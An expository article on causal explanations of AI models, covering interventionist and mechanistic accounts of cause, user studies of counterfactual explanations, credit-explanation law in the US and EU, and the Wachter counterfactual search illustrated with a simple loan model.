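# Causal explanation of statistical AI models: counterfactual and mechanistic accounts

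## What a trained model is and what a causal explanation must supply

A causal explanation of an AI model states what made the model give one output rather than another. Applicants rejected by a lender's model ask for such explanations, and so do engineers who have to repair a faulty model. Researchers offer mainly two kinds. A counterfactual explanation states how an input would have had to differ for the model to give another output. A mechanistic explanation describes the parts of the model, what they do, and how their organisation produces the behaviour. Both rest on ideas about cause that philosophers, statisticians and biologists developed for other things, such as drugs, barometers and nerve cells. A trained model is unusual among these because anyone with a copy can inspect and alter all of its inner workings, even though nobody designed them.

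### How training produces a model

A statistical AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as f_θ, where θ stands for all the parameters. Training means looking for values of θ that make the loss small, where the loss measures how badly the model's outputs fit a set of examples. In a neural network, which chains many simple units together in layers, most of the parameters are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. The training program runs the network on a batch of examples, averages the errors, adjusts the weights to reduce that average, and moves on to the next batch. It uses batches because the weights may fluctuate if it trains on one example at a time, according to Wollowski (2024) in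 *Large Language Models*.

A classifier is a model whose output is a category. A lender's classifier, model A, has two input variables, income and savings, both in thousands. It approves a loan if 2 × income + savings is at least 100. An applicant with an income of 30 and savings of 20 scores 80, so model A refuses her. Training on records of old loans and whether each was repaid could have produced the 2 and the 100. Networks that recognise objects in photographs are also classifiers, but much larger. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define such a network, and that after training it consists of millions of weights.

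A language model predicts the next token, which may be a word or a piece of a word. In an example from *Transformers* (Wollowski, 2024), the model is given "Thanks for all the" and assigns a probability to "fish" and to every other possible next token. To write a text, a program uses these probabilities to pick one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

### Three senses of "statistical"

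People call such models statistical and mean at least three different things by it.

Calling a model statistical may mean that it learns from correlations. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the example of a shop whose customers tend to buy toothpaste and floss together. Sales data are enough to predict one purchase from the other, without any assumption about whether one causes the other. Similarly, a credit model can use any variable that correlates with repayment, whether or not that variable causes repayment.

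They may mean that the parameters are estimates. A partly random procedure computed them from a finite sample and could have produced different values. *Understanding understanding* (2020) notes that networks end up with different weights if they start from different initial conditions or see the examples in a different order. An account of one network's parts may therefore fail for another network of the same design trained on the same data.

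Or they may mean that the output is a probability, or is drawn at random from a probability distribution. A language model can give two different replies to the same prompt because chance enters when the program draws a token from a list of probabilities. Computing that list from the prompt is ordinary arithmetic with a fixed result.

All this makes it tempting to offer a statistical explanation of an output, one that places the case in a population: people with low incomes have defaulted more often, so a refusal was to be expected. That may be a true remark about the lender's old records. It does not trace what happened when this application went through model A, where particular numbers entered a particular formula. The formula came from correlations, but the steps from application to refusal are as definite as those in a pocket calculator. (Some philosophers deny that a mathematical function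 contains causes at all. The running program, at any rate, is a physical process that one can interfere with.)

### What counts as a cause

A why-question nearly always contains a contrast. Asking why the lender refused rather than approved may need a different answer from asking why it refused rather than passed the file to a loan officer. A causal explanation also needs a set of variables that could have taken other values, a way of setting one of them from outside (an intervention), and an outcome that changes when someone does so. To show how the change comes about, it also needs a mechanism connecting the variable to the outcome.

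Interventionism is the account of cause that connects most of these, and the philosopher James Woodward has developed it in most detail. Its basic idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, is that a cause is something one could in principle use to change its effect. In Woodward's definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables V, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y or its probability distribution while other interventions hold all the other variables in V fixed at some value.

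Because direct causation is defined relative to a set of variables, income can be a direct cause of model A's decision under one choice of V and not under another, even though the model is the same. If V contains only income, savings and the decision, income is a direct cause. If V also contains the score, income is no longer a direct cause, because it affects the decision only through the score, and changing income while the score is held fixed does not change the decision.

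"At some value" matters too, because the other variables can be held at values they don't actually have. Suppose two switches are both on, and either alone is enough to light a lamp. This is a case of overdetermination. Turning off one switch leaves the lamp lit, but if the other is held off, the first determines whether the lamp is lit. Each switch is therefore a direct cause. Effects can also cancel. Let Z = bX and Y = aX + cZ, so that X affects Y both directly and through Z. Substituting gives Y = (a + bc)X, so if a = −bc, no intervention on X alone changes Y. Holding Z fixed reveals the direct effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore classifies X as a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

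Not every meddling with X is an intervention. Falling air pressure lowers a barometer's reading and also brings a storm, so the reading predicts the storm without causing it. An intervention I on X, for the purpose of finding out whether X causes Y, has to meet four conditions:

- I alone sets X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
- I does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X. Handing out a pill breaks this condition if the handing out makes patients feel better and the drug does nothing.
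- Nothing that affects Y by another route is behind I. An experimenter who watches the air pressure and sets the needle to match would still find that needle and storm go together.
- I leaves the other causes of Y, those that do not lie on the path through X, as they were.

These conditions are stated in causal terms, so they cannot explain causation to somebody with no notion of it. But an experimenter can still use them without already knowing whether X causes Y. Medical researchers need randomisation, placebos and considerable luck to come close to meeting them. This is easier in a network, where an engineer can overwrite one number in memory and let the rest of the program run as before.

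### The structural causal model and the three rungs

A structural causal model expresses these ideas mathematically. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) defines it as having four parts: background variables U, whose values come from outside the model; variables V, whose values the model determines; a function for each variable in V, which gives its value from its direct causes and the background variables; and a probability distribution over U. An intervention, which Judea Pearl writes do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

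Their smallest example is a game with two dice, in which X is the sum and Y the difference. If a player sees that the sum is 2, both dice must show one, so the difference is 0 and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. If a player instead announces the sum as 2 whatever the dice show, the probability of a zero difference is unchanged, so P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6.

Model A fits the form easily. Income and savings are the background variables, and the model has two functions: score ← 2 × income + savings, and decision ← "approve" if the score is at least 100, otherwise "refuse".

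Pearl sorts causal questions into three rungs. Association, P(y | x), concerns how likely y is when we observe x. Intervention, P(y | do(x)), concerns how likely y would be if we set x. The counterfactual rung, P(y_x | x′, y′), concerns how likely y would have been under x, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Bareinboim and colleagues work out a medical case in which the answers at the three rungs differ.

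| Rung | Question about the drug | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share survived among those who took it, and among those who did not? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everybody took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of those who went without and died, what share would have lived with the drug? | about 2% |

A quarter of the patients in this invented population have a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, all the resistant patients survive and all the others die. Without it, 70% of the resistant patients survive and 30% of the others. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors prescribe the drug mostly to people who have it. The drug therefore looks effective in the records because most of the people who take it are resistant, and an official who treated everyone on the basis of those records would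 cause many deaths. According to the counterfactual figure, the doctors missed almost none of the patients they could have saved.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, data from one rung of the causal hierarchy do not settle questions on a higher one. The data underdetermine the answer because they fit several incompatible accounts equally well.

Pearl concluded from the hierarchy that a machine learning system that only optimises some property of the data it observes stays on the rung of association, however well it does so. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) extends this to virtually all current large language models, on the ground that they learn exclusively from observational data. The mathematics is sound, but that premise is too strong. After first fitting language models to text, developers now put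 them through a good deal of reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and learns from the consequences. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning under intervention in their table of rungs. The argument still supports a narrower claim, that fitting a model to predict text does not by itself guarantee right answers about what an action would bring about.

That dispute is over what a model can work out about the world. The hierarchy limits what an investigator can find out about the model much less. Bareinboim and colleagues remark in a note, with molecular biology and Newtonian physics in mind, that anyone who has the mechanisms themselves can simulate them and read off any causal fact. The remark applies better to a trained network than to either of those fields.

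The rungs still limit what an investigator may claim. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to a language model that refuses harmful requests. If the model's activations (the numbers its units produce for a given input) at some layer predict refusal, the investigator may say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the investigator has shown an effect under the conditions tested, but has not yet found *the* mechanism of refusal or gained any assurance about new attacks. If the investigator asks which change would have made the model refuse a single harmful prompt that it answered, the answer holds only for that run.

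Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about models as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too pessimistic for the simplest case. Pearl set counterfactuals apart because nobody can repeat a patient's history without the drug she took. A network, however, can process the same prompt again with one activation altered and everything else the same. It is harder to show that the altered activation represents what the investigator claims, such as "harmfulness", and that it would do so on other prompts.

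### What a mechanism is

An intervention can show that X makes a difference to Y without showing how. Philosophers of biology have written the most about the how. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a set-up to a finishing condition. In one of its examples, a neuron releases molecules of neurotransmitter, which diffuse across a gap, bind to receptors on the next cell and depolarise it. The neurons, molecules and receptors are the entities, and releasing, diffusing and binding are among the activities. The definition includes activities because, on this account, an entity is a cause only through what it does. The account also requires continuity. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow must stand for an activity that somebody can specify, or the explanation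 has a gap.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* compares this definition with a rival one from Stuart Glennan, on which a mechanism is a complex system that produces a behaviour through the interaction of its parts. It adds that writers in this tradition have mostly declined to give strict necessary and sufficient conditions. Machamer and his co-authors limited their account to neurobiology and molecular biology and left open whether it applies to other fields. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, apply the idea to language models and combine it with interventionism. On this approach, researchers propose a part of the mechanism, alter it, and observe how the behaviour changes, much as a geneticist knocks out a gene.

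Applying the mechanistic account to neural networks raises a difficulty that biologists seldom face. At the lowest level, a network's units perform very few kinds of activity, namely multiplying, adding, and applying some simple non-linear function. A record of every such step from prompt to output would have no gaps, so it would fully meet the account's demand for continuity, but it would help hardly anyone understand why the model produced that output.

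### A complete description that answers no question

Deep learning models are closed, deterministic systems, and their builders know for certain how each component depends on the others. Yet explaining the arithmetic step by step does not tell anybody whether the model copes with a certain kind of input, treats groups of people fairly, or is safe to deploy. The Stanford AI Lab calls this "something of a paradox". Millière and Buckner similarly think that writing out a language model as one gigantic composite function would be useless for explaining what it does in a specific context.

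"Closed" here means that the program contains every dependence among its parts. Someone outside the network can always intervene on those parts. This would not be possible in a model of the whole universe, where, according to Pearl (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), "causality disappears because interventions disappear".

Lillicrap and Kording argue that trained networks are hard to understand because they have no short description. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 255,168 different games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. When they wrote, networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions. They argue that this is because most of what such a network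 contains comes from the world, which is full of facts that follow from no rule, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

Physicists avoid a similar problem with gases by using temperature and pressure instead of tracking the motions of countless atoms. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that this approach would work for brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells are not. A network's weights seem more like brain cells in this respect. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more optimistic, suggesting that some description shorter than the full list of weights and activity values should exist. There is no guarantee that such a description would be satisfying, and it could still be a list of 100,000 numbers.

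Even if there is no short description of everything a network can do, there may be a short, true explanation of why it gave one output rather than another. In causal abstraction, for example, researchers look for a simpler causal model that behaves like the network under matching interventions. The difficulty therefore lies at least as much in choosing variables as in the length of the description, and the right choice depends on what the person asking wants to know.

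### Four questions in one

People who ask "Why did the model say that?" may want to know different things. The refused applicant may want to know which inputs made the difference, her income or her savings. An engineer may want to know which internal parts made the difference. Model A has only the score and its comparison with 100, whereas a language model may have thousands of candidates. An auditor may ask about the training history: why does income count double, and why is the threshold 100? The answer is in the old loan records and the fitting procedure, not in the applicant's form. Lillicrap and Kording think this last question is the most promising, because people understand the code that trains a network.

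Zhang and colleagues show that researchers have used much the same tools to study the effects of inputs, training examples and model components. They score an input by covering part of a picture with a grey square and seeing how the prediction changes. They score a training example by leaving it out, training again and comparing the results, and they score a component by disturbing it while the model runs. Each method intervenes on a different set of variables, and a score from one is little guide to the others. The methods also need different amounts of computation, since leaving out each example in turn requires a new training run for each one.

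The remaining question is about facts in the world, such as why the applicant earns 30, whether her savings would also grow if she earned more, and whether a higher income makes people repay or merely accompanies something else that does. Experiments on model A cannot answer any of this, because nothing in model A represents how the applicant got her money. The two sorts of cause are easy to distinguish in a network that forecasts storms from barometer readings, where the reading causes the forecast but not the storm.

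## What people and the law ask of an explanation

Psychologists and philosophers studied how people explain things to one another long before anyone wanted explanations of neural networks. In 2019 Tim Miller reviewed their work for computer scientists in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, credit him with popularising the idea that explanations of AI should resemble the ones people give.

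Miller's central point is that everyday why-questions contain a contrast, which the person asking often leaves unsaid. An event has more causes than anyone could list (the computer's power supply was also a cause of model A's refusal), and people pick out one or two, preferring unusual causes and those that somebody could have controlled. They care more about causes than probabilities, so a statistical explanation is unlikely to satisfy a refused applicant. They also fit the explanation to what the listener already knows.

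When people see something as an agent, they explain its behavior by its purposes. "Mary opened the fridge to get some milk" explains the opening by what Mary wanted. Gyevnar and colleagues call such explanations teleological and contrast them with mechanistic ones, which cite earlier events or conditions. Both kinds can be acceptable answers to the same question. A pen has ink because somebody filled it, which is a mechanistic explanation, or because it needs ink to write, which is a teleological one. Knowing a purpose also helps with prediction. Somebody who intends to drive home will take another route if the usual one is closed, so an observer who knows the intention but nothing about the roads can predict that the driver will get home.

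An explanation can be contrastive without being counterfactual, though many developers took the point about contrast as an argument for counterfactual explanations. "Your income is too low" explains why the lender refused rather than approved, but doesn't describe what would have happened if something had been different. Gyevnar and colleagues also report from earlier experiments that people pick different facts when they explain an event than when they imagine it turning out differently. People name the drunk driver as the cause of a crash, but when they imagine how it might not have happened, they tend to change something the victim controlled, such as the route home, which hardly anyone would call the cause.

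Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, note that people who reflect on an imagined misfortune come up with about twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. They also cite a review of 117 papers on counterfactual explanation, only 21% of which included any user testing. Developers who called their counterfactuals good for people mostly relied on intuition.

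### Satisfaction and the ability to predict

An explanation may give people only the feeling of understanding. That feeling can arise merely because the explanation is familiar or offers a plan of action. Genuine understanding requires true beliefs about the causes and the ability to draw correct conclusions from them about similar cases. People are poor judges of whether they genuinely understand something. They overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth.

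Experimenters therefore need separate measures for the feeling of understanding and for understanding itself. Questionnaires about satisfaction and trust measure the feeling. To test understanding, researchers usually ask participants to predict what the system will decide. Prediction is only a proxy, because a person can predict well from something that is merely correlated with the real cause.

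Warren and colleagues used both measures. They told 127 participants that they were testing an app, SafeLimit, which judges whether a person is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app applied a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, time spent drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty. Participants first judged 40 cases and saw the app's answer after each one. With the answer, 41 participants read a counterfactual explanation, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another 43 read a causal explanation, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The remaining 43 read only that he was over the limit. All participants then judged 40 new cases without feedback or explanation. The accuracy figures below cover both rounds, and the other two columns are sums of ratings on five-point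 scales.

| What participants read | Correct predictions | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People were reliably more accurate with counterfactuals than with bare descriptions (p = 0.003), by roughly two more correct answers in 40. Guessing would have given about 50%, since half of the cases were over the limit. Accuracy with causal explanations did not differ reliably from accuracy with either of the others, although a separate test found a trend in the order shown in the table. People rated counterfactuals well above causal explanations for satisfaction and trust, but neither kind differed reliably from a description that explained nothing.

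The comparison is somewhat unfair to causal explanations. The counterfactual gives a participant two facts, that 4 units put John over the limit and that 3 would not have, while the causal sentence repeats a number already on the screen. Warren and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the low ratings. A causal explanation that stated a general rule might well have done better.

Whichever explanation people had read, their accuracy rose between the first and second rounds for categorical inputs (gender and a full or empty stomach) but stayed flat for numerical ones (units, weight and duration). Income and savings are also numerical, so an applicant may find it harder to learn how a lender treats them than how it treats a categorical input such as home ownership.

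Because most people already know something about drinking and driving, Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne (2023) compared that domain with an unfamiliar one, chemical safety, in four experiments with 731 participants. People again found counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but again predicted the system's decisions no better with them. Counterfactuals did help more when participants had to make the decisions themselves. People judged more accurately in the familiar domain when the system was right, but less accurately there when it made mistakes.

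Gyevnar and colleagues, summarizing this work, write that counterfactuals are also better at improving prediction. That is true in comparison with no explanation, but neither Warren and colleagues nor Celar and Byrne found counterfactuals reliably better than causal explanations at helping people predict what a system will decide.

An explanation can do harm when it makes people think they understand a system better than they do. Warren and colleagues review an earlier test of a simulated app that advised on insulin doses. Users who received contrastive rules reported understanding the app better than users who received no explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow the advice even when it was wrong.

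### Purposes and self-driving cars

Gyevnar and colleagues tested whether people still prefer counterfactuals when the system looks more like an agent than a blood alcohol formula does. They made 14 short traffic animations, each with one blue car. A first group of 54 people watched seven scenes each, and the researchers told half of them that the blue car was self-driving. For every scene, participants described what the car did, explained its actions in terms of its goal, explained how the scene influenced it, and described changes to the scene that would make it act differently. The researchers set aside the plain descriptions, and another 382 people rated the remaining 986 explanations.

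Raters preferred answers about goals or influences to counterfactual ones. The differences were small for quality (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10) and smaller still for trust. How much an explanation seemed to the rater to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions was a better predictor of a high rating, whatever question its writer had been answering. It made no difference whether the writer had thought of the car as self-driving or as an ordinary car with a driver. Of the plain descriptions, 38% mentioned what the car was trying to do, though nobody had asked for that.

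This weakens the case for counterfactuals, though less than it may seem. The counterfactual prompt asked writers for changes to the scene and told them that the car's new actions need not be the best ones. Answers to that prompt are hardly explanations, and some writers struggled to think of any. Gyevnar and colleagues also point out that a counterfactual can express a purpose, as in "if the car had not stopped, it would have run over the pedestrians". Their prompt steered people away from that form.

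The experiment measured only how good the explanations seemed, and participants did not have to predict the car's next move. The researchers had designed the blue car's movements themselves, so there was no driving software for an explanation to describe correctly or incorrectly. The finding that people like explanations that cite a purpose is therefore no evidence that a purpose explains what a trained model did. For model A, "to avoid bad loans" explains why the lender uses the model, but not why the model refused this applicant. The problem is more serious with chatbots, because they readily give reasons for their own replies.

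### Mistaking the model for the world

An explanation can be true of the model and still mislead. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wants a higher salary. One group considered nine factors. A second group also learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group learned this too and received a counterfactual explanation for each factor. Some of these explanations were silly, such as that the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

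Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with, for example, an office plant to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom get one to raise his salary. Tešić and Hahn took the recommendation as a measure of causal belief. Counterfactual explanations raised the recommendation ratings compared with both the prediction alone and no AI system (p < 0.001 in both cases), but did not raise expectations further than the prediction already had. So the stronger recommendations did not simply reflect a belief that the plant was a better sign of a high salary. An advanced degree and the choice between the public and the private sector were exceptions, probably because people already thought of them as causes.

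The effect was small. Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people, half of whom also read a warning. Those who received both explanations and the warning read that AI systems learn correlations, and that the explanations were about those correlations rather than what causes higher salaries. The effect appeared again without the warning, but with it recommendations fell (p = 0.01) to about the level among people who had seen only the prediction.

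This is encouraging, but participants saw the warning on its own page and again before the questions, so it was more prominent than a line of small print would be. A recommendation is also an imperfect measure of belief, since some participants may have taken the warning as a hint about how to answer. The mistake is easy to make because "If you had owned a plant, the system would have predicted more" may be correct about the system, yet it differs by only a few words from a claim about salaries.

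### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Legislators have mostly cared less about whether an explanation satisfies people than about whether it lets them check and dispute a decision. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people who are denied credit to specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. It is not enough to say that the lender followed its internal standards or that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score. A lender could not simply tell an applicant who scored 80 that model A requires 100, but it could give "insufficient income" as a reason.

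The official commentary on the regulation adds that a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. But the lender must name the factors that actually led to the refusal, even if the applicant cannot see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to repaying a loan.

A list of factors therefore satisfies the American duty. A counterfactual satisfies it only if it mentions the principal reasons, and it may not, because the easiest way to reverse a decision can be to change a variable that contributed little to it. The lender does not have to provide a mechanism, and a diagram of a network would not satisfy the duty because it contains no reasons.

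The factors a lender reports can depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The commentary accepts various methods for scoring systems and describes two. The lender may report the factors on which her points fall furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. Model A gives her 60 points for income and 20 for savings. If people who only just pass average 70 for income and 32 for savings, her larger shortfall is in savings, by 12 points against 10. If all applicants average 90 and 25, her larger shortfall is in income, by 30 points against 5.

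With two input variables, the lender would report both, but with thirty variables and room for four reasons, the choice of method can determine which reasons the applicant receives. Each method makes a different comparison, and neither tests whether changing an input would change the decision.

### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

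A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. In its answer to CK, the company gave a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. To the Austrian court that referred the case, this answer seemed to contradict the facts, because the score indicated very good credit.

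That court's expert wanted the company to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned her on each factor, and the intervals within which different people receive the same value. He also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The Court of Justice, by contrast, held that the person has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. But the complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it.

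The judges added that a national court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual may therefore satisfy the European rule. However, the judges left that finding to national courts and did not specify which of the possible variations a company should report. Model A, for example, would have approved the applicant with an income of 40, savings of 40, or many combinations of smaller changes.

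The words "actually applied" amount to a demand that an explanation be faithful as well as intelligible. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what really produced the output. If Dun & Bradstreet had worked out counterfactuals from the equally weighted score that it described to CK, they would have been easy to follow but false of the assessment that lost her the contract.

A bare list of factors probably falls short. CK would learn which of her data the company used, which the Court requires, but little about how they led to the result. In 2019 another Austrian court had already found the remark about equal weights insufficient. A full mechanism fails because it is too long, but a short one might pass. For model A, "income counts double, savings count once, and the total must reach 100" is a complete account that any applicant can check. For a network with millions of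 weights, the company would have to write a summary, and somebody would have to show that it is faithful.

Companies often reply that their scoring methods are trade secrets. The Court does not accept this as a general ground for refusal. The company must give the information it claims is secret to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

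### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, creates a separate right to an explanation. It covers decisions that a deployer, such as a bank, makes on the basis of output from the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III, including those that assess creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Because data protection rules cover decisions that a machine makes alone, the right matters most when a person makes the decision with a model's help.

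Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical force is doubtful for now. In July 2026 the European Union amended the Act and postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. The postponement does not affect Article 86 itself, which is in Chapter IX according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rule for that classification is in the postponed part of Chapter III. Until December 2027, a lender could well argue that it does not owe anyone an explanation under Article 86.

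Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in service when Chapter III takes effect only if their designs later change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs don't change.

A counterfactual about the model would probably not be enough for Article 86. Suppose a loan officer sees model A's refusal, reads the file and turns the applicant down. Model A would have approved her with an income of 40, but the officer might still have refused her. She needs to know whether the model's score settled the officer's decision or was one factor among several. A list of the main factors would cover the elements of the decision, including any that the officer added. The article's wording also calls for a modest mechanistic account of which part of the work each person or system did. This account need not describe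 the model's internal workings.

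## Computing a counterfactual explanation of one decision

The Court of Justice left open which of the many possible variations a lender should report to a refused applicant. A program needs a rule to pick one. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed reporting the smallest change to the input that would have given the desired output. Later methods usually build on this rule.

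Each explanation assumes that every variable it does not mention stays the same. Wachter and colleagues hoped that these explanations would help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. A lender could provide such explanations without describing the model's inner workings.

### The objective and the search

During training, a program holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They hold the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

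λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real input, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input, y′ is the output she wanted, and d measures how far x′ is from x. The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second penalizes changes to the applicant's real input. The number λ sets the weight of the first penalty. The program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, raises λ, searches again, and stops once the output is close enough to y′.

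The distance d has to combine variables with different scales, such as income in thousands and years in a job. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by the variable's median absolute deviation. To get this number, the program finds the median income in the data, works out how far each person's income is from it, and takes the median of those differences. It then adds up the scaled changes:

d(x, x′) = Σ |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

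Changing a variable that differs a lot from person to person therefore adds little to the distance. Because the scale uses medians, a few millionaires in the data hardly affect it. Adding absolute rather than squared differences also tends to leave most variables unchanged, which makes the explanation shorter.

Suppose the deviations in the lender's data are 10 for income and 5 for savings. Treating model A's score as the output and 100 as the target, the program minimises

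λ(2 × income + savings − 100)² + |income − 30|/10 + |savings − 20|/5

If savings stay at 20, income must rise to 40, a distance of 10/10 = 1. If income stays at 30, savings must rise to 40, a distance of 20/5 = 4. Raising both gives a distance between these, such as 2.5 for an income of 35 and savings of 30. The method therefore returns the change in income, and the lender can write, "If your income had been 40, we would have approved your loan."

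The search approaches this answer as λ increases. At λ = 0.001, the penalty for missing the target is so small that the best x′ is the applicant's original data, with a score of 80. At λ = 0.01 the best income is 38.75, for a score of 97.5, and at λ = 0.1 it is 39.875, for a score of 99.75. The income never quite reaches 40, so the developer has to round up or aim slightly above the threshold.

With a neural network, a search can get stuck where every small step makes the objective larger, even though a better answer exists. Wachter and colleagues therefore start from several random points and keep the best result. They suggest that the other results can serve as alternative explanations. Model A would give no alternatives this way, because its objective has a single lowest point and every search would lead to the same change in income.

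### How the distance selects the explanation

Wachter and colleagues show how the choice of distance d affects the counterfactual, using a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to be different for the network to predict an average grade. The data coded white students as 0 and black students as 1, but at first the program returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 and −1.0. They then ran the program once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual. The table gives the results for two students under three distances.

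| Distance | White student, grades 3.7, exam 48.0, predicted above average | Black student, grades 3.3, exam 28.0, predicted below average |
|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | Grades −1.6, exam 45.9 | Grades 5.3, exam 28.9, white |
| Squared differences, scaled by standard deviation | Grades 3.5, exam 33.1 | Grades 3.4, exam 33.4, white |
| Absolute differences, scaled by median absolute deviation | Grades 3.7, exam 32.4 | Grades 3.3, exam 33.5, white |

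Every row uses the same network. Grades have a much smaller range than exam scores, so even a very large change in grades adds little to the unscaled distance, and using that distance produces a grade average below zero. The two scaled distances produce sensible and fairly similar results, though only the last leaves the grades unchanged.

Model A behaves in the same way. With squared differences and the same deviations, the closest approved input has an income of about 39.4 and savings of about 21.2, so the explanation mentions both. The deviations might instead have been 4 for income and 10 for savings, if the lender's past customers had similar salaries but very different savings. Under the original distance, the closest approved input that changes only income would then be 10/4 = 2.5 away, and the closest that changes only savings would be 20/10 = 2 away. The lender would therefore tell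 the applicant to save more, even though neither she nor model A had changed.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to this. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of annual income, while a competitor's might make it equivalent to $10,000, so the two could explain similar refusals differently. Barocas and colleagues think the sensible measure is how much money, effort or time a change would require of the applicant. But that differs from person to person, and a lender could learn it only by prying into people's lives.

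Wachter and colleagues offered their distance measure as a first choice for others to refine, and thought several varied explanations would often be more useful than the single closest one. But whoever refines the measure must decide which changes count as small, and the applicant usually has no say in that.

### Sparsity, diversity, plausibility and actionability

Later methods add requirements to closeness, and each can change what the applicant reads.

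Sparsity means changing few variables. In the loan example, it rules out changing both income and savings, but it gives no reason to prefer one over the other, since each is a single change. Diversity means returning several different explanations, such as an income of 40, savings of 40, and an income of 35 with savings of 30. The applicant can then choose among them.

Plausibility means the altered input should resemble real cases. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) measures this by the average distance from the altered input to its nearest neighbours in the training data. Suppose nearly everyone in the lender's records with an income of 40 has savings of about 30. A method that requires plausibility may then return an income of 40 with savings of 30, although model A would have approved the applicant with that income and savings of 20. The explanation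 mentions savings because of a pattern in the records, and the applicant may conclude that she needed both changes.

Actionability means changing only what the person can change. If a wage agreement fixes the applicant's pay, the program can hold income at 30 and return savings of 40. Developers commonly treat age and race as unchangeable for the same reason. This makes the advice more practical, but Barocas and colleagues warn that it can hide the fact that a decision depended largely on race and leave people believing that they could have controlled the outcome.

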